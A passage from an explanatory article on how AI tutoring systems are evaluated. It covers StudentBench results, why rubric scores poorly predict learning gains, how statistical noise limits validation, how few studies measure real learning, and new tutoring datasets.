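| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 |

Of the 12 AI tutors, Opus 5 had the highest conversation score but only the tenth-best learning gain. The human tutors had the lowest conversation score but a better learning gain than most of the AI tutors. Across the 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation between the two measures was about −0.01.

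The rules were crude, which explains some of this. One required a message of at least 140 words containing a solution, which suits typed chat better than speech. Another required an invitation to try a problem in the tutor's first five messages. Only 10% of the human sessions met it, probably because people on a video call start with greetings. Nearly every AI session met two of the other rules, so those rules could not distinguish between AI tutors. The researchers say they did not validate the rules as predictors of learning.

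The experts' ratings did predict how often students pressed a button to dispute the marking of a practice answer. Tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred drew fewer disputes (a rank correlation of 0.77). Students disputed about 11% of the Quantitative answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate, but its students still gained 13.0 points, about the same as Gemma's.

Models near the bottom of these teaching rankings still produced gains close to those of human tutors. This doesn't show that the rankings are worthless, because the study detected no significant difference in learning among the 12 tutors (p = 0.755 after correction for multiple tests). Either the tutors taught equally well, in which case no ranking could have predicted their gains, or they differed slightly and the study was too small to show which rankings were right.

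### What it would take to validate a rubric

To validate a rubric, researchers need to score a set of tutors with it and measure the learning gains of students randomly assigned to each tutor. If the rubric captures good teaching, tutors with higher scores should produce larger gains. Researchers should then repeat the check with new tutors, because they could have adjusted the rubric to fit the first set.

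StudentBench comes close to this design and shows why it is hard. Students' average gains with its 12 tutors ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Each average came from about 160 sessions and had a standard error of about 1.2 points, so 12 identical tutors would have produced a spread almost as wide. Comparing the squared standard error with the squared standard deviation suggests that about 80% of the variation between tutors was noise.

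With that much noise, even a perfect rubric would usually fail a significance test. If only about 19% of the variation in measured gains is real, a rubric that captured every tutor's true effect would correlate with the measured gains at about √0.19, or 0.44. With 12 tutors, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

More students would reduce the noise, but cutting it to a fifth of the variation would take about 2,800 sessions per tutor, or 34,000 in all. At the $50 per session that the researchers paid, that would cost about $1.7 million.

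Testing more tutors would also help. If the true correlation between a rubric's scores and how well tutors teach were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 tutors to detect it reliably with exact measurements of learning gains, and about 160 with measurements as noisy as StudentBench's. There aren't 160 models worth testing, but researchers could create more tutors by giving each model several sets of instructions.

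The easiest improvement is to include tutors that differ more, such as one that gives away every answer. If the tutors' true effects had a standard deviation of 3 points, 160 sessions per tutor would be plenty. But a rubric, like task accuracy, can separate terrible tutors from decent ones and still fail to separate two decent ones.

Researchers can also test whether a behaviour that rubrics reward helps students learn, by instructing one model to show it with half the students and not with the others. Northcutt and colleagues made a similar comparison, though not for this purpose, when they chose instructions for their tutors. The longer version told tutors to have students try before getting hints, to guide them to their own mistakes, and to ask for explanations, which is much of what tutoring rubrics look for. In an early pilot of 326 sessions, average gains were 8.9 points with the longer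 instructions and 14.3 with the short ones. The pattern reversed in later groups, where Opus 5's Quantitative students gained 18.8 points with the longer instructions and 15.3 with the short ones, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's gained 19.2 and 14.7. None of these differences was significant after adjustment, and the later groups took part at different times, so the effect of the instructions remains unknown.

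In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and colleagues compared students in a university AI course who all used GPT-4o-mini with no teaching instructions. They averaged how directly the model had helped each student before each of three exams, which students took without AI. They then tested how much better that average predicted exam scores than the student's earlier results and the kinds of message the student had sent.

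| Exam | Variation explained without the level of help | Variation explained with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.3% | 14.3% | 0.072 |
| Second | 30.3% | 31.4% | 0.104 |
| Third | 24.0% | 25.0% | 0.149 |

The level of help added one or two percentage points, with more direct help going with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third. This is weak evidence against a rubric that scores tutors by how much help they hold back. At most 173 students took each exam, and reliably detecting an extra percentage point would take 500 or more. The level of help also varied little between students. The automatic grader agreed with people on only 75.3% of replies, and its errors were mostly confusing a full explanation with a full solution.

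Comparing students who use the same tutor is easy, because every session provides a rubric score for the tutor and a learning gain for the student. But a student who asks thoughtful questions will get better replies and will probably do better on the exam anyway. Randomly assigning students to different versions of a tutor removes this problem, and large platforms already do it. Khan Academy ran about 20 product tests in seven months. If it scored both versions in each test with a rubric and gave the students an exam without help a week later, it could compare the change in rubric score with the change in learning about 20 times.

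### How few studies measure learning

Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of tutoring with language models up to August 2026 and sorted them by the strongest claim about learners that each could support.

| Level | What the study measured | Studies whose strongest evidence is at this level |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component of the tutor, or single replies | 12 |
| E2 | The quality of the teaching | 49 |
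| E3 | What students did next, or how they did on the task | 17 |
| E4 | Learning gains in real students | 9 |
| E5 | Transfer to new material, or retention after a delay | 1 |

While 87.5% of the studies assessed teaching quality in some way, only ten (11.4%) measured what people learned. The only study at the top level is the NUMI experiment, which tested middle-school students about a week after they practised.

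These percentages are not failure rates, because some of the 88 studies built a simulated student or an automatic grader and never claimed to improve learning. The levels rank studies by the claims they can make, not by how well they were carried out, so a careful study of teaching quality may be better work than a sloppy trial. Of the 62 studies that gave the tutor an explicit teaching strategy, and so had more reason to claim that it teaches, ten (16%) measured human learning.

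The audit is also incomplete. Its 88 studies leave out the Turkish trial of GPT-4, the Eedi trial, and Contractor and Reyes's experiment, which tested students again after a week. StudentBench appeared after the cutoff. Including these would add a few studies that measure learning, but studies that only rate the teaching would still outnumber them several times over.

Few studies connect the stages of tutoring, either. Only 20 of the 88 built an explicit estimate of what the learner knew, and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next. Nine linked the estimate to a teaching strategy and then to a later result for the student or the task. In the other studies, it would be hard to tell whether a tutor that failed had misjudged the student or had judged correctly and then taught badly.

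The survey *LLM Agents for Education* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work up to May 2025 and argued that evaluation should "move beyond task accuracy" to learning gains, trust and engagement, which would need new benchmarks and datasets. Since then, TutorBench, KMP-Bench, TutorMoments and TeachArena have begun scoring how a model teaches, not just whether it gets the answer. Most of them compare a model with experts' opinions or with other models, so learning gains are still largely unmeasured.

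### Why the data are scarce

Chat logs are plentiful, but a log can validate a rubric only if the student took tests without help before and after the tutoring, and someone can match those tests to the right conversation. Matching a test taken a week later, or a state exam in the spring, requires a record of who each student is, which anonymisation is meant to remove. The tutoring company often holds the conversations while the school holds the scores, so neither can match them alone.

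Learning data is harder to collect from children because researchers usually need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement, and a school has to give up lesson time for the tests. StudentBench avoided these obstacles by recruiting paid adults, which is a large part of why it could run thousands of sessions in two months. But its results don't show how a 12-year-old would respond to the same tutors.

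Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025), in *TeachLM*, list logistics, privacy and doubts about quality among the reasons for the shortage. They also explain that developers can pay annotators to write good code or legal answers but cannot get realistic student data the same way, because an adult pretending not to understand fractions does not make a child's mistakes. When Google paid contractors to play students, the conversations were too noisy to train on.

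Adak and colleagues find that benchmarks still centre on mathematics because its answers and errors are easy to define. Smaller sets cover English as a second language and Earth science. Nobody has tested whether scoring methods tuned on mathematics still work for a history essay, where several answers can be right. Models are also less reliable in some languages than in others, and StudentBench required its participants to read and write English.

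### What researchers are building

TeachLM draws on a much larger collection of real tutoring. Polygence, a company that pairs students with PhD-level tutors for research projects, has more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one sessions in over 150 subjects. A project usually lasts four to six months, so the data show the same student and tutor over time, which few other collections do. The company says at the start of each call that it is being recorded, excludes people who have opted out, and removes identifying details before using the data for training.

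Cleaning the transcripts to protect privacy removes tutors' personal stories and references to their background. Perczel and colleagues found that building rapport and offering personal guidance took up to a quarter of the first session, so a model trained on the cleaned transcripts is exposed to less of that work than the students were.

The researchers compared language models with human tutors on six simple measures of conversation. Students did about 30% of the talking with a human tutor and 5% to 15% with standard models. Human tutors averaged 72 words before letting the student speak, while most models averaged 150 to 300. Training a model on the transcripts moved it towards the human figures on all six measures.

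Perczel and colleagues call these measures proxies and warn that a model optimised for them might still teach badly. An earlier randomised trial on the platform linked more student talk to greater academic confidence and satisfaction, which are not test scores. More than 80% of completed projects end in something the student can show, such as a paper or a podcast. These are real outcomes, but the tutor helped produce them, so they do not measure what the student can do alone.

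Researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Cornell launched the National Tutoring Observatory, which aims to collect and openly release one million teacher-student interactions. The Gates Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the US National Science Foundation support it. Ai2 has released TutorMoments, including its transcripts and teachers' labels. Both help developers see how people tutor. But a teacher's judgement that a pupil needed a harder question is still an opinion, and checking it would require the pupil's later test score.

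The StudentBench release from Northcutt and colleagues covers fewer hours, but it includes unaided tests from before and after each session. The de-identified data also contain more than 175,000 chat messages and about 45,000 answered practice problems. Without recruiting anyone, other researchers can write a new rubric, score the conversations with it, and see whether it predicts gains better than the six rules did. However, the noise in the gains limits how small a difference they could detect.

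Adak and colleagues say the field lacks repeated observations of the same learners that connect their history, what the tutor did, how they performed after a delay, and whether they could handle new material. For a child learning to add fractions, that would mean a first test, the full tutoring conversation, another test the following week, and a question in a form the child had not practised. The National Tutoring Observatory's million interactions could supply the conversations, but unless tests come with them, developers who train models on them won't know which tutors the models should imitate.
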